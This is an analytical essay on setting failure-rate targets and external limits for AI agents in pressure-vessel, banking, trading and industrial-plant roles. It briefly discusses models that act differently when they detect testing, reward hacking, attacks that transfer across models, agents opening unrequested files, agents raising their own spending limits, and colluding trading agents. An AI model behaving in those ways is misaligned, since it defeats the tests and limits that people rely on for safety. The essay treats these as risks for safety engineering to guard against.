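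In general, the chance of a hazardous error on a task is

*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*), summed over every situation *x*,

where *q*(*x*) is the share of tasks in which the situation arises and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the agent makes a hazardous error in it. For conventional software that always responds to a situation in the same way, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1.

The result describes the agent and the plant together. If changing the sensors made the dangerous coincidence ten times as common, the agent would make 7.3 errors a year, even though nobody had changed the agent.

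ISO/IEC (2024) accept a version of this reasoning in TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety. They note that a trained model is often deterministic even though its output looks probabilistic. If the test inputs are similar enough to those in use, testers can calculate a confidence limit on the error rate for a given distribution of inputs, though not an absolute bound. Where nobody can prove a core function correct, ISO/IEC would derive an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system. They call this use of statistics relatively novel. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, agrees that statistical methods could in theory evaluate software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, but reports that their use for safety-related software is controversial.

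The theory works well for a shutdown function that reads one pressure gauge, because engineers can describe nearly everything the gauge might show. It works less well for requests in ordinary language, where *q*(*x*) is largely unknown. A correct yearly average can also hide clusters of errors. If the outdated readings all came from one faulty sensor, the agent might make no errors for six years and then four in a week. The shutdown system would have to act all four times, perhaps with the same silent fault each time.

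ISO/IEC suggest giving rare but dangerous situations a larger share of the tests than they have in real work. This finds more faults, but testers must weight the results to work out the error rate in real use. Suppose restarts make up 1 per cent of an agent's work and half of its tests, and the agent makes an error in one in 1,000 restarts and one in a million of its other tasks. The tests would show about 500 errors per million tasks, but the rate in real use would be about 11 per million.

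A rate therefore needs stability, as the objection holds. How much stability an agent has depends on the kind of change.

### Five kinds of change

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so *f*(*x*) is a number between 0 and 1, which the formula can handle. The agent has a rate per task for as long as the model, its settings and the mix of work stay the same. If the randomness were switched off, that rate would no longer apply, and the new one might not be lower, because some situations would then produce an error every time. The rate would also no longer apply if the number of attempts changed. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a forbidden action on each attempt has a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one in five attempts.

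If an agent keeps notes, its chance of error on a task can depend on what it wrote earlier. One false note, such as a record of a permission that nobody gave, could affect every later task. If the company erases the notes on a fixed schedule, the agent still has a failure rate, but the rate applies to the whole period between resets. With a weekly reset, one observation is a week of 1,400 tasks. A test that starts every task with an empty memory misses the errors caused by earlier notes.

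Simulating whole weeks is feasible. Supporting the vessel's budget requires 30 years of error-free work, or about 1,570 weeks. At five minutes a task, each week takes nearly five days to simulate, so 1,000 copies of the agent could simulate them all in about ten days. If the company never erased the notes, each task would depend on the ones before it, and simulating a single year would take 253 days however many copies the company ran. An agent with permanent memory has no settled failure rate, and its record at one age may not predict its behaviour at another.

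Each version of a model has its own rate of hazardous errors, which lasts until the supplier updates the model. An average over versions might describe none of them. If nine out of ten versions each make 0.01 hazardous errors a year and the tenth makes five, the average is about 0.5 a year.

Even a small update can have wide effects on a model's behaviour. ISO/IEC point out that training data added to reduce one risk can weaken a model's handling of another. Ladkin cites research on neural networks whose decisions depended on the order of their training data, so a supplier could retrain a model on identical data and get different behaviour. If a supplier updates a model without telling its customers, they go on relying on a failure rate that no longer applies.

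**Learning during operation.** Some systems continue to adjust their learnt parameters in service. ISO/IEC warn that this undermines earlier testing, because the system's behaviour moves steadily away from what the testers examined. The system has an error rate at any given moment, but that rate may change. Suppose an agent starts at 0.05 hazardous errors a year, half the vessel's budget, and its rate doubles every year. It would have a 93 per cent chance of completing its first year without a hazardous error, but after five years its rate would be 1.6 a year.

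Testers can instead measure the learning process as a whole. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 with adaptive controls, meant to let the pilot fly normally even if the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Ladkin quotes researchers who describe checking such controls with randomised simulations across the full range of flight conditions. If every flight starts from the same trained network, the results give a failure rate per flight that includes the effects of learning. This works for learning that starts from a known point and lasts a limited time. The rate would no longer apply if the network carried over what it learnt from one flight to the next.

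**Opponents and strategic behaviour.** A situation that arises by accident in one task in 100,000 could arise in every task once an attacker learns how to create it. Testers can measure how often a particular set of attacks succeeds, but that rate holds only until attackers try something else. Adding a second model may not help much, because inputs designed to fool one model often fool models with a different design, according to ISO/IEC.

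A model that acted strategically would raise the same problem. Its violation rate in a test would measure only its behaviour when it detects a test. In the plant it would still make some number of errors a year, but they might depend on an opportunity that had not yet arisen, such as an unattended night shift. A clean record before that opportunity would be almost no evidence of how the model would behave afterwards.

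ISO/IEC describe a simpler problem called reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In their example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people could score highly by following one person around and miss a critical event elsewhere. The measured score can improve while protection gets worse, even if the system has no hidden aim.

### Technology classes and usage levels

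ISO/IEC classify AI components by how well engineers can establish their safety and by their role in safety. Engineers can develop and review a class I component entirely under existing functional safety standards. For class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

One system can contain components of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. An agent that takes open-ended requests probably belongs in class III, because nobody can yet specify everything it should do or check that it behaves as specified.

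There are six usage levels, which separate roles that a plant manager might otherwise lump together as "using AI".

| Usage level | Part played by the AI | Example at the pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety system, which can act on its decisions automatically | An agent trips the shutdown |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the shutdown sensor |
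| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that makes automatic decisions | A coding agent writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety function that makes no automatic decisions | A coding agent writes the safety system's diagnostic display |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent adjusts the outlet valve |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of strict separation | An agent drafts maintenance reports and has no access to the controls |

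An agent that controls the vessel is at level C even if it never interacts with the shutdown system. ISO/IEC's example of this level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. In 2024, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods for a class III component at any level from A1 to C. The company would have to move the agent to level D, for instance by setting fixed limits that prevent it from raising the pressure.

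The scheme requires training to finish before the system enters service, except at level D, which allows learning during operation. An agent with a lasting memory fits this rule awkwardly, because its behaviour can change in service while its learnt parameters stay the same.

Ladkin doubts that the scheme is based on a sound understanding of AI. He reads TR 5469 as describing a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it and then produces something like a prediction. But in an adaptive controller, the neural network is part of the controller, and its output is a command to the machinery. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address such controllers.

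Some sentences he quotes differ from the published text, which distinguishes a model from its learnt parameters rather than an algorithm from a model, so part of his criticism may no longer apply. His point about commands still matters for the vessel, because a wrong command moves the valve, while a wrong prediction does harm only if someone acts on it. He also observes that courts may treat TR 5469 as a guide to accepted practice even though it contains no requirements.

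### The next edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. Under the scope of Part 1, the standard would apply on its own to class I algorithms, but to class II algorithms only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope contains no similar provision for class III. The corresponding sentence in the draft of Part 3, on software, mentions all three classes but is too garbled to show what it permits.

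A note in Part 1 says that a safety integrity level (SIL) can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. A company could therefore run a class III language model on a computer suitable for SIL 2. That would limit how often the computer failed dangerously, but the model could still send the wrong command while the computer was working perfectly.

The IEC draft would also require companies to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in their hazard analysis, but it leaves security measures to other standards.

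Some of this may change before publication. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for approval in June 2026. Voting on Part 1 has closed, but IEC still lists it as in development. The listed changes to Part 1 include a clearer distinction between the safety integrity level (SIL) a function requires and the systematic capability it achieves. Systematic capability grades how well the function's development guards against design faults. The distinction would make it harder to present a low measured error rate as a SIL.

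TS 22440 is also unfinished. A joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing it, according to BSI, Britain's standards body. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026. The draft standard includes class II components, but they will have no finished requirements to meet until the series is published.

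In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reports that nobody he knows working on the third edition sees how a deep neural network could meet Part 3. Many of them were also working on TS 22440, which he calls much more detailed than TR 5469. He says TS 22440 covers "encapsulated" networks, which suggests that conventional equipment around the network would provide much of the protection.

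### Self-evolving safety components in EU law

Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026) notes that the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 without a transition period. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body must take part for six higher-risk categories. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one of these is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists a similar category for machinery with such systems built in, where the outside assessment covers only those systems.

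It is unclear whether a model that stopped learning before it went on sale counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a certification company that sells outside assessments, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. On that reading, most safety components based on machine learning would need outside assessment. But "self-evolving" could equally describe only components that keep changing after sale. The manufacturer could then assess a model that no longer learns itself, even though people may understand that model no better than one that still learns.

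Both categories concern safety functions, so an agent that only controlled a machine would fall outside them, even if its errors made the safety functions act more often.

Europe's AI Act would have added further requirements, but a package of amendments stopped its high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Council gave the package its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation (Ståhl and Romani, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, 2026), so the regulation could apply for about 19 months without them.

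Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake. The machine keeps no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Without such records, a company would also struggle to count failures, let alone calculate how often they occur.

### Alternatives to a number

Engineers can also control systematic failures by requiring more careful development where the consequences are worse. The draft of IEC's Part 3 does this by grading its techniques according to the systematic capability the software needs. This approach is attractive when nobody can run enough tests, because it doesn't require a measured failure rate. But it relies on a specification that reviewers can compare with the program. ISO/IEC explain that in machine learning the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so reviewers have no individual statements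 to trace. Ladkin counts more than 50 documentation requirements for code under the current Part 3, and expects no assessor to believe a language model's assurance that it has met them. Graded development is therefore much better suited to the permission rules and valve limits around an agent than to the agent itself.

A hazard analysis of the whole system can find dangers that testing an agent against its instructions would miss. Khlaaf recommends methods of this kind, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. In one of her examples, a self-driving car could move into the correct lane before a turn, as required, and still force another driver to brake hard. The safety requirement therefore limits how sharply other road users may have to slow down or swerve. A similar analysis of the vessel would include the agent's hazardous errors that break no instruction. The company would still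 have to judge how often the hazards it identified would occur.

Khlaaf also proposes declaring an operating envelope, which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars. For the vessel's agent, the envelope might list five permitted tasks, a range of pressures and flow rates, and the sensors in use. This would answer much of the objection about unstable use, provided that something blocks requests outside the envelope. However, the envelope doesn't specify how often each permitted situation occurs, so two plants could both stay inside it and have very different error rates.

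Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. ISO/IEC give two examples. In the first, a replacement sensor has a different voltage offset, which shifts the data a model receives. In the second, a model estimates how close a worker may safely stand to a machine. If the company speeds up the machine, the model's answers become wrong even though its inputs look the same.

A company can deal with updates by freezing the agent at one version and agreeing in advance which changes are allowed, what tests each change must pass and how to undo it. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve such a plan together with a medical device. ISO/IEC advise developers to plan update procedures from the earliest design stages, including how to tell when an update is safe to install and whether it has failed. A plan works well for a change to a valve limit, which engineers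 can examine separately, but the tests for a new model would have to cover everything the agent does.

A company could also revise its estimate of the risk while the system runs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for a simulated convoy in which automated vehicles follow one with a human driver. A neural network reads speed-limit signs. Another program compares each image with the training images and flags it if any of its three colour channels differs too much from theirs. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence, then uses that warning and the vehicles' speed, spacing and sensor quality to assign the convoy one of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the machine learning. In the worst state, the vehicles switch to simpler cruise control.

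This responds to changing conditions faster than a yearly review could. But the program detects only unfamiliar images, and a network can also misread familiar ones. False alarms also add up across the three colour channels. If each channel wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary images, the program could wrongly flag up to 3 per cent. The company would also still need to set a target for how much risk it accepts, so that it could use the updated estimate to decide when to stop the agent.

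These methods work best when combined with a failure rate. Keeping the system within a defined operating envelope and freezing its version make conditions stable enough for the rate to be meaningful. Hazard analysis identifies which errors to count, and monitoring shows when the rate no longer applies.

### When a numerical target is still useful

A target for the agent itself can guide a decision under these conditions:

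- The target counts events in the plant, such as demands on the shutdown system, and not breaches of the agent's instructions.
- The agent has a short list of permitted tasks, and the company logs how often each occurs.
- The model, instructions, tools and settings stay fixed.
- The agent does not learn in service, and the company erases its memory on a schedule that the tests reproduced.
- Nobody who might want to cause an accident can influence what the agent reads, and the company has evidence, beyond good test results, that the model does not behave differently when unobserved.

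The last condition is the hardest to establish. If any of the conditions is not met, the company can assume that the agent will send a dangerous command whenever it can, and set the target for the equipment that has to block the command. At the vessel, that equipment could be a separate limit on the outlet valve. If the limit fails, the next dangerous command raises the pressure, the shutdown system acts, and the operators take the agent out of service. Each failure of the limit therefore causes one demand on the shutdown system, however often the agent misbehaves. A SIL 1 limit is still just good enough if almost nothing else causes demands.

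## What this permits in financial roles

A bank can often recover a misdirected payment or compensate the customer, so it can tolerate far more frequent errors than a chemical plant can, as long as they stay small and separate. But it may not survive thousands of errors in one morning, and nobody can undo a market crash once other traders have reacted to it.

### Two tolerances for money

The target for the pressure vessel was a frequency of fatal accidents. For financial losses, a bank needs both an expected yearly loss and a maximum loss from one cause. The first is what errors cost per year, averaged over many years. The second is the most that a single fault can cost before someone stops it. An agent that loses £2,000 once a week and one that loses £5 million once in 50 years both cost about £100,000 a year on average, but only the £5 million loss could ruin a small bank.

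The bank can decide what expected yearly loss to accept by comparing it with what the agent saves. Unlike an employer protecting workers' lives, a bank that risks only its own money can stop adding checks when the next one would cost more than it saves. It has less freedom with customers' money, since £2,000 may be all a customer has. The maximum loss depends on how much the bank could lose and still operate normally. A bank with yearly profits of £20 million might, for example, accept an expected loss of £250,000 a year and a maximum of £2 million from one cause.

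### A payments agent

Suppose this bank's agent makes 125,000 payments a year, or 500 on each of 250 working days, with an average value of £2,000. One per cent of them are unauthorised, the bank's checks miss 5 per cent of those, and the bank recovers nothing. The expected loss is

125,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × £2,000 = £125,000 a year.

That is about 62 wrong payments. If they occur independently, the number will fall between 47 and 78 in about 19 years out of 20, so the yearly loss will usually be between £94,000 and £156,000. A bank can budget for that, much as a shop budgets for theft. The 1 per cent rate is an assumption. At the 19.2 per cent that Zhang and colleagues measured on tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour, the yearly loss would be £2.4 million.

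Now suppose a bad update corrupts the list of payees, and all 500 of a day's payments go to the wrong accounts. Each is for £10,000, the most the bank allows in a single payment, so the loss is £5 million. If the checks worked as usual, they would stop 95 per cent of these payments and cut the loss to £250,000. But checks that read the same corrupted list could approve every payment, which is the common-cause problem again.

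The cap on single payments doesn't stop any of this, because every payment is within it, but a limit on the day's total does. Payments on an ordinary day total £1 million, so a limit of £1.5 million leaves room for a busy day and stops the agent after 150 corrupted payments. The table assumes, for illustration, one day of corrupted payments every 20 years, and adds its average yearly cost to the cost of everyday errors.

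| Unauthorised payments | Daily total limit | Expected yearly loss | Largest loss in a day | Within both tolerances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | £375,000 | £5 million | No |
| 0.1% | None | £262,500 | £5 million | No |
| 1% | £1.5 million | £200,000 | £1.5 million | Yes |
| 0.1% | £1.5 million | £87,500 | £1.5 million | Yes |
| 5% | £1.5 million | £700,000 | £1.5 million | No |

The original agent passes both tests with the daily limit, but without it even an agent that breaks its instructions a tenth as often fails both. Lowering the violation rate does not reduce the £5 million, but the rate still matters because above about 1.4 per cent, the everyday errors and the rare corrupted day together push the expected loss over £250,000.

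The daily limit resets every morning, so the bank could lose £4.5 million if nobody noticed the fault for three days. Wrong payments of ordinary size would add up to only £1 million a day and never reach the limit. The maximum loss from one cause is therefore the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone stops the agent. To stay within £2 million, the bank has to compare each day's payments with an independent record before the next day's begin. If the agent hits the limit, the bank should also keep it locked until a person has found out why.

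### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in conventional trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that this function used to determine when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

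On 1 August the missed server received orders with the switch on. The old function started and kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

Knight had several chances to catch the fault. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the disabled function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they happened, had no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software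 enforced it. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in under a second.

The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those as well. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so the company would have lost about $50 million even if someone had needed only five minutes to understand the problem and disconnect the router.

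Knight's record before that morning would have been little help in predicting the loss, because the old function had not run for nine years. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system, but the SEC found that it had not considered whether its other systems needed better controls. The 2012 loss caused serious capital problems, and 11 months later Knight's parent company combined with another trading company.

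A language model usually takes seconds per step, so it could not send millions of orders by itself in 45 minutes. But it can start a program that does, or many copies of the model can run at once. The payments bank would face a similar problem if its agent could make a day's 500 payments in one minute. A daily evening check would come too late, and only the limit would cap the loss.

### Limits outside the algorithm

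US rules already required the kind of limit that Knight lacked. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control at the last point before its orders reached the market. Controls earlier in the chain could not help, because the router itself was creating the bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

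The rule applies to a broker's access to the market, so it would also cover orders from a language model. The broker sets the thresholds and could technically comply with a limit too high to prevent a ruinous loss, though the rule does require the chief executive to certify the controls every year.

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more specific. Investment firms must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before sending it, and must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. They must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat before the system switches off until a staff member turns it back on. A working limit of that kind would have stopped Knight's router early, even if nobody understood the fault.

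Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the payments agent locks at 11 o'clock, 350 payments remain unmade, and some of them may be wages. Rules on operational resilience cover such disruptions. Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within a limit they set themselves, even in severe but plausible conditions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to test their systems, report major incidents and plan for the loss of critical technology suppliers. A bank that uses a payments agent therefore needs another way to make urgent payments, which should not depend on the same model.

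### Supervisors on AI agents

The main US guidance on the risks of bank models, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised the guidance with two other agencies in April 2026. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so a daily limit on an agent's payments would probably fall outside the guidance too. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the excluded tools under the general expectations for risk management. The agencies also planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

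Bank examiners have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, including whether banks have kill switches, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC suggests that banks apply stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. Its example is a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

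This is close to the reasoning in the payments example. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility and the scope of an agent's permissions among the factors a bank might consider. It also says monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which correspond roughly to the two tolerances. But the framework creates no enforceable standards, so a bank could ignore the daily limit without breaching the framework.

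British regulators long held that their existing rules were enough for AI, but they have become less sure about agents. Payment Expert (2026) explains that payment law requires a customer's explicit consent to start a payment, and that nobody has settled how this applies when an agent does so. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has asked how customers can authorise an agent to make many transactions and who pays when one is wrong, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Until someone answers these questions, a bank cannot fully calculate its expected loss from customers' own agents, because it does not know which losses it will bear.

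The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange loans or invest at speed and scale. Some of these products may need FCA authorisation. The FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, according to *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a review for the FCA recommended that consumers be able to give an agent limited, revocable and verifiable authority. A spending limit enforced by the customer's bank would limit an agent's authority better than an instruction to the agent would.

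The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025, and included AI agents in their scope.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in November 2026 that agents at many institutions could respond to the same information in the same way, moving deposits and investments faster than banks or regulators could react. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. In that case, violation rates would not reveal the danger.

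### Verdicts by role

British financial companies already use agents in most of these roles. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which Business Quarter cites, 80 per cent of respondents used agents to support decisions under human control. Some 46 per cent had agents that act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of companies, so they do not measure how much money the agents control.

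| Role | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | Acceptable at current violation rates | The agent gains access to payments or customer records, or people act on its work unread |
| Proposing payments | Acceptable if software also checks each proposal | A clerk's approval is the only check |
| Paying within limits | Acceptable for small payments, with a daily total limit and daily reconciliation | The agent can reach the limits, or everyday losses exceed the bank's tolerance |
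| Trading within limits | Acceptable on a small scale, with an automatic stop | Many companies' agents are likely to trade the same way at once |
| Changing the limits | Not acceptable | A person decides on each change and the agent cannot apply it |

**Research and drafting.** A wrong figure in a draft does little harm if someone checks it before using it. The main risk is that the agent may open private files it was not asked to read, as one agent did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. A bank cannot recover a leaked customer record as it might recover a payment, so the agent should have access only to the files its task needs.

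**Proposing payments.** Having the agent propose payments for a clerk to approve may be no safer than letting it pay. A clerk who spent one minute on each of 500 daily proposals would need more than eight hours. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If clerks refused the same share of unauthorised payments, about 1,080 would go through each year and cost £2.2 million, 17 times the loss in the original example, where checks missed only 5 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the testers were reviewing coding commands, but it suggests using software to match each proposal with an invoice and a known payee, so that the clerk examines only the few that don't match.

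**Paying within limits.** The conditions in the payments example are enough for a bank that accepts the example's two tolerances. The bank can reduce the expected loss further by holding payments to new payees for a day. If the delay let staff stop half of the wrong payments that the checks had missed, everyday losses would fall from £125,000 to £62,500. The limits must run on a system that the agent has no credentials for. The bank should also test them after each update by attempting payments that they should block.

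**Trading within limits.** A company can cap its own loss by limiting each order, its total position and the day's losses, with every limit enforced after the agent decides. These limits don't protect the market. If 100 companies each let an agent sell up to £20 million of bonds, and the same news prompts all of them to sell, £2 billion of bonds reach the market at once while every agent stays within its limit. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has also warned that trading agents could collude, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

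No single company can measure this risk, because it doesn't know how its competitors' agents will respond. The Bank of England is studying it with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which simulates markets with AI agents as portfolio managers. The Bank of England is also exploring kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Good results from such simulations, together with a way to halt trading across the market, would justify larger limits. For now, a company should keep its agents' positions small enough for the market to absorb even if similar agents elsewhere sell at the same time.

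**Changing the limits.** If an agent can raise its own daily limit, the bank can no longer state a maximum loss. A lower violation rate does not solve this, because one violation could remove the protection against all the others. The bank could let the agent adjust its limit below a fixed ceiling of, say, £1.5 million, but it would then have to judge the agent by that ceiling. An agent can safely recommend a higher limit, with its reasons, to a person who has separate credentials and enough time to consider it.

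## What this permits in industrial plants and infrastructure

In a plant, limits on an agent have to work on every command, because one wrong valve position can injure someone. A plant has no equivalent of the daily payment total that a bank can limit to cap its losses. For each role the agent fills, the company has to identify the hazard, work out how often it could arise, and check what would still protect people if the agent made a mistake.

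| Role | Hazard | How often it can arise | Safeguards that remain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data and advising | An operator follows wrong advice | With each recommendation that affects the process | The operator, the normal controls, the shutdown system | Acceptable if such recommendations are few |
| Drafting procedures or control code | A fault enters the plant and stays there | With each change installed | Review, testing, the shutdown system | Acceptable for ordinary controls |
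| Changing settings within bounds | A wrong setting raises the pressure | With each change of setting | A separate limit, the shutdown system | Acceptable if the limit is independent |
| Switching equipment | A machine starts while someone is working on it | With each switching command | Interlocks and hand-applied locks | Acceptable only behind conventional interlocks |
| Acting as the alarm or shutdown | Nothing responds to a dangerous rise | About one demand a year | A relief valve, if there is one | Not acceptable |

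These verdicts use violation rates from simulated office work, errands and coding, so an agent in a control room could do better or worse.

Official guidance sets a similar limit. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. It ranks a plant's systems from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The guidance is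 voluntary and sets no failure rate for AI systems.

### Reading data and advising

CISA recommends that plants send data out to the AI without giving it standing access back in. An agent connected this way cannot move a valve, however often it breaks its instructions. It can still cause harm through the people who read its output.

One of the guidance's examples is a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed fault could be worse, particularly if the company has cut back its regular inspections because it relies on the AI. The AI would then have taken over a protective role from the inspections, and nobody would have assessed it for that role.

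Advice on valve settings needs more care, because following it can be almost the same as letting the agent act. If the vessel's agent proposed 200 settings a day, about 7.7 proposals a year would be hazardous, while the limit is 0.1. An operator who caught nine in ten of these would still let through 0.77 a year, and people who approve requests all day probably catch far fewer.

At five proposals a week, the agent would make a hazardous one about once in 36 years, which is within the budget even if nobody checked. If all five were of the kind where agents are more likely to overstep, it would make one every two years. An operator who caught nine in ten of these would let one through every 20 years, and that catch rate is reasonable to expect with so few proposals to check.

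The operator must still be able to judge the AI's proposals. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and suggests training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear.

### Drafting procedures and control code

Control code written by an agent is ordinary software once it is installed in the plant. Engineers can read it, test it and freeze it, and the evidence they gather about it remains valid when the supplier replaces the model that wrote it. This is a large advantage over having an agent run the plant directly. Adelard notes that many proposed nuclear uses of AI are in design and maintenance, where checking the output may be more feasible than during operation.

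The main danger is that a fault stays in place until something triggers it. Suppose an agent drafts 50 changes a year to the vessel's control code, one in 100 contains a hazardous fault, and review and testing catch nine in ten of those. The company would install a faulty change once in 20 years on average. If each fault caused one demand on the shutdown system before engineers found and repaired it, the agent would use up half the vessel's budget. That is tolerable only if the reviewers work independently of the agent. If a second copy of the same model wrote the tests, it might misread the specification in the same way.

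CISA advises companies to test first on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then on the live plant. Written procedures need a similar test, with an operator walking through each step, because a procedure that omits one valve can look complete on paper.

The shutdown logic is different because a fault there disables the safeguard that makes mistakes elsewhere tolerable. A company should not let one agent draft both the control code and the shutdown logic, but it may not always know when this has happened. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more code written by language models, and regards this as a particular concern for the nuclear industry. CISA tells operators to ask vendors how they have built AI into their products, but a list of a product's components may not show which ones a language model wrote.

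### A learning controller in a Japanese chemical plant

Some plants already let a learning system change settings. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from similar chemicals. Conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady while making the best use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa automated these adjustments with a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

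The controller learned on a simulator, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2022) announced this result that March. Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing.

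ENEOS's AI controller has been in routine use for more than four years. The company reports that the model has caused no problems and that the plant uses about 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch the controller off and return to conventional control.

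In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff puts the controller's reliability at 100 per cent. By the rule of three, four years without a problem give an upper limit of about 0.75 problems a year, which is 7.5 times the vessel's budget for hazardous errors. The first 35 days would have been consistent with as many as 31 a year. Engineers also installed a revised model in April 2022, so the record covers more than one version. Control Global, whose coverage Yokogawa sponsored, does not report how often the limits or interlocks took effect, which would be the most useful figure for a safety analysis.

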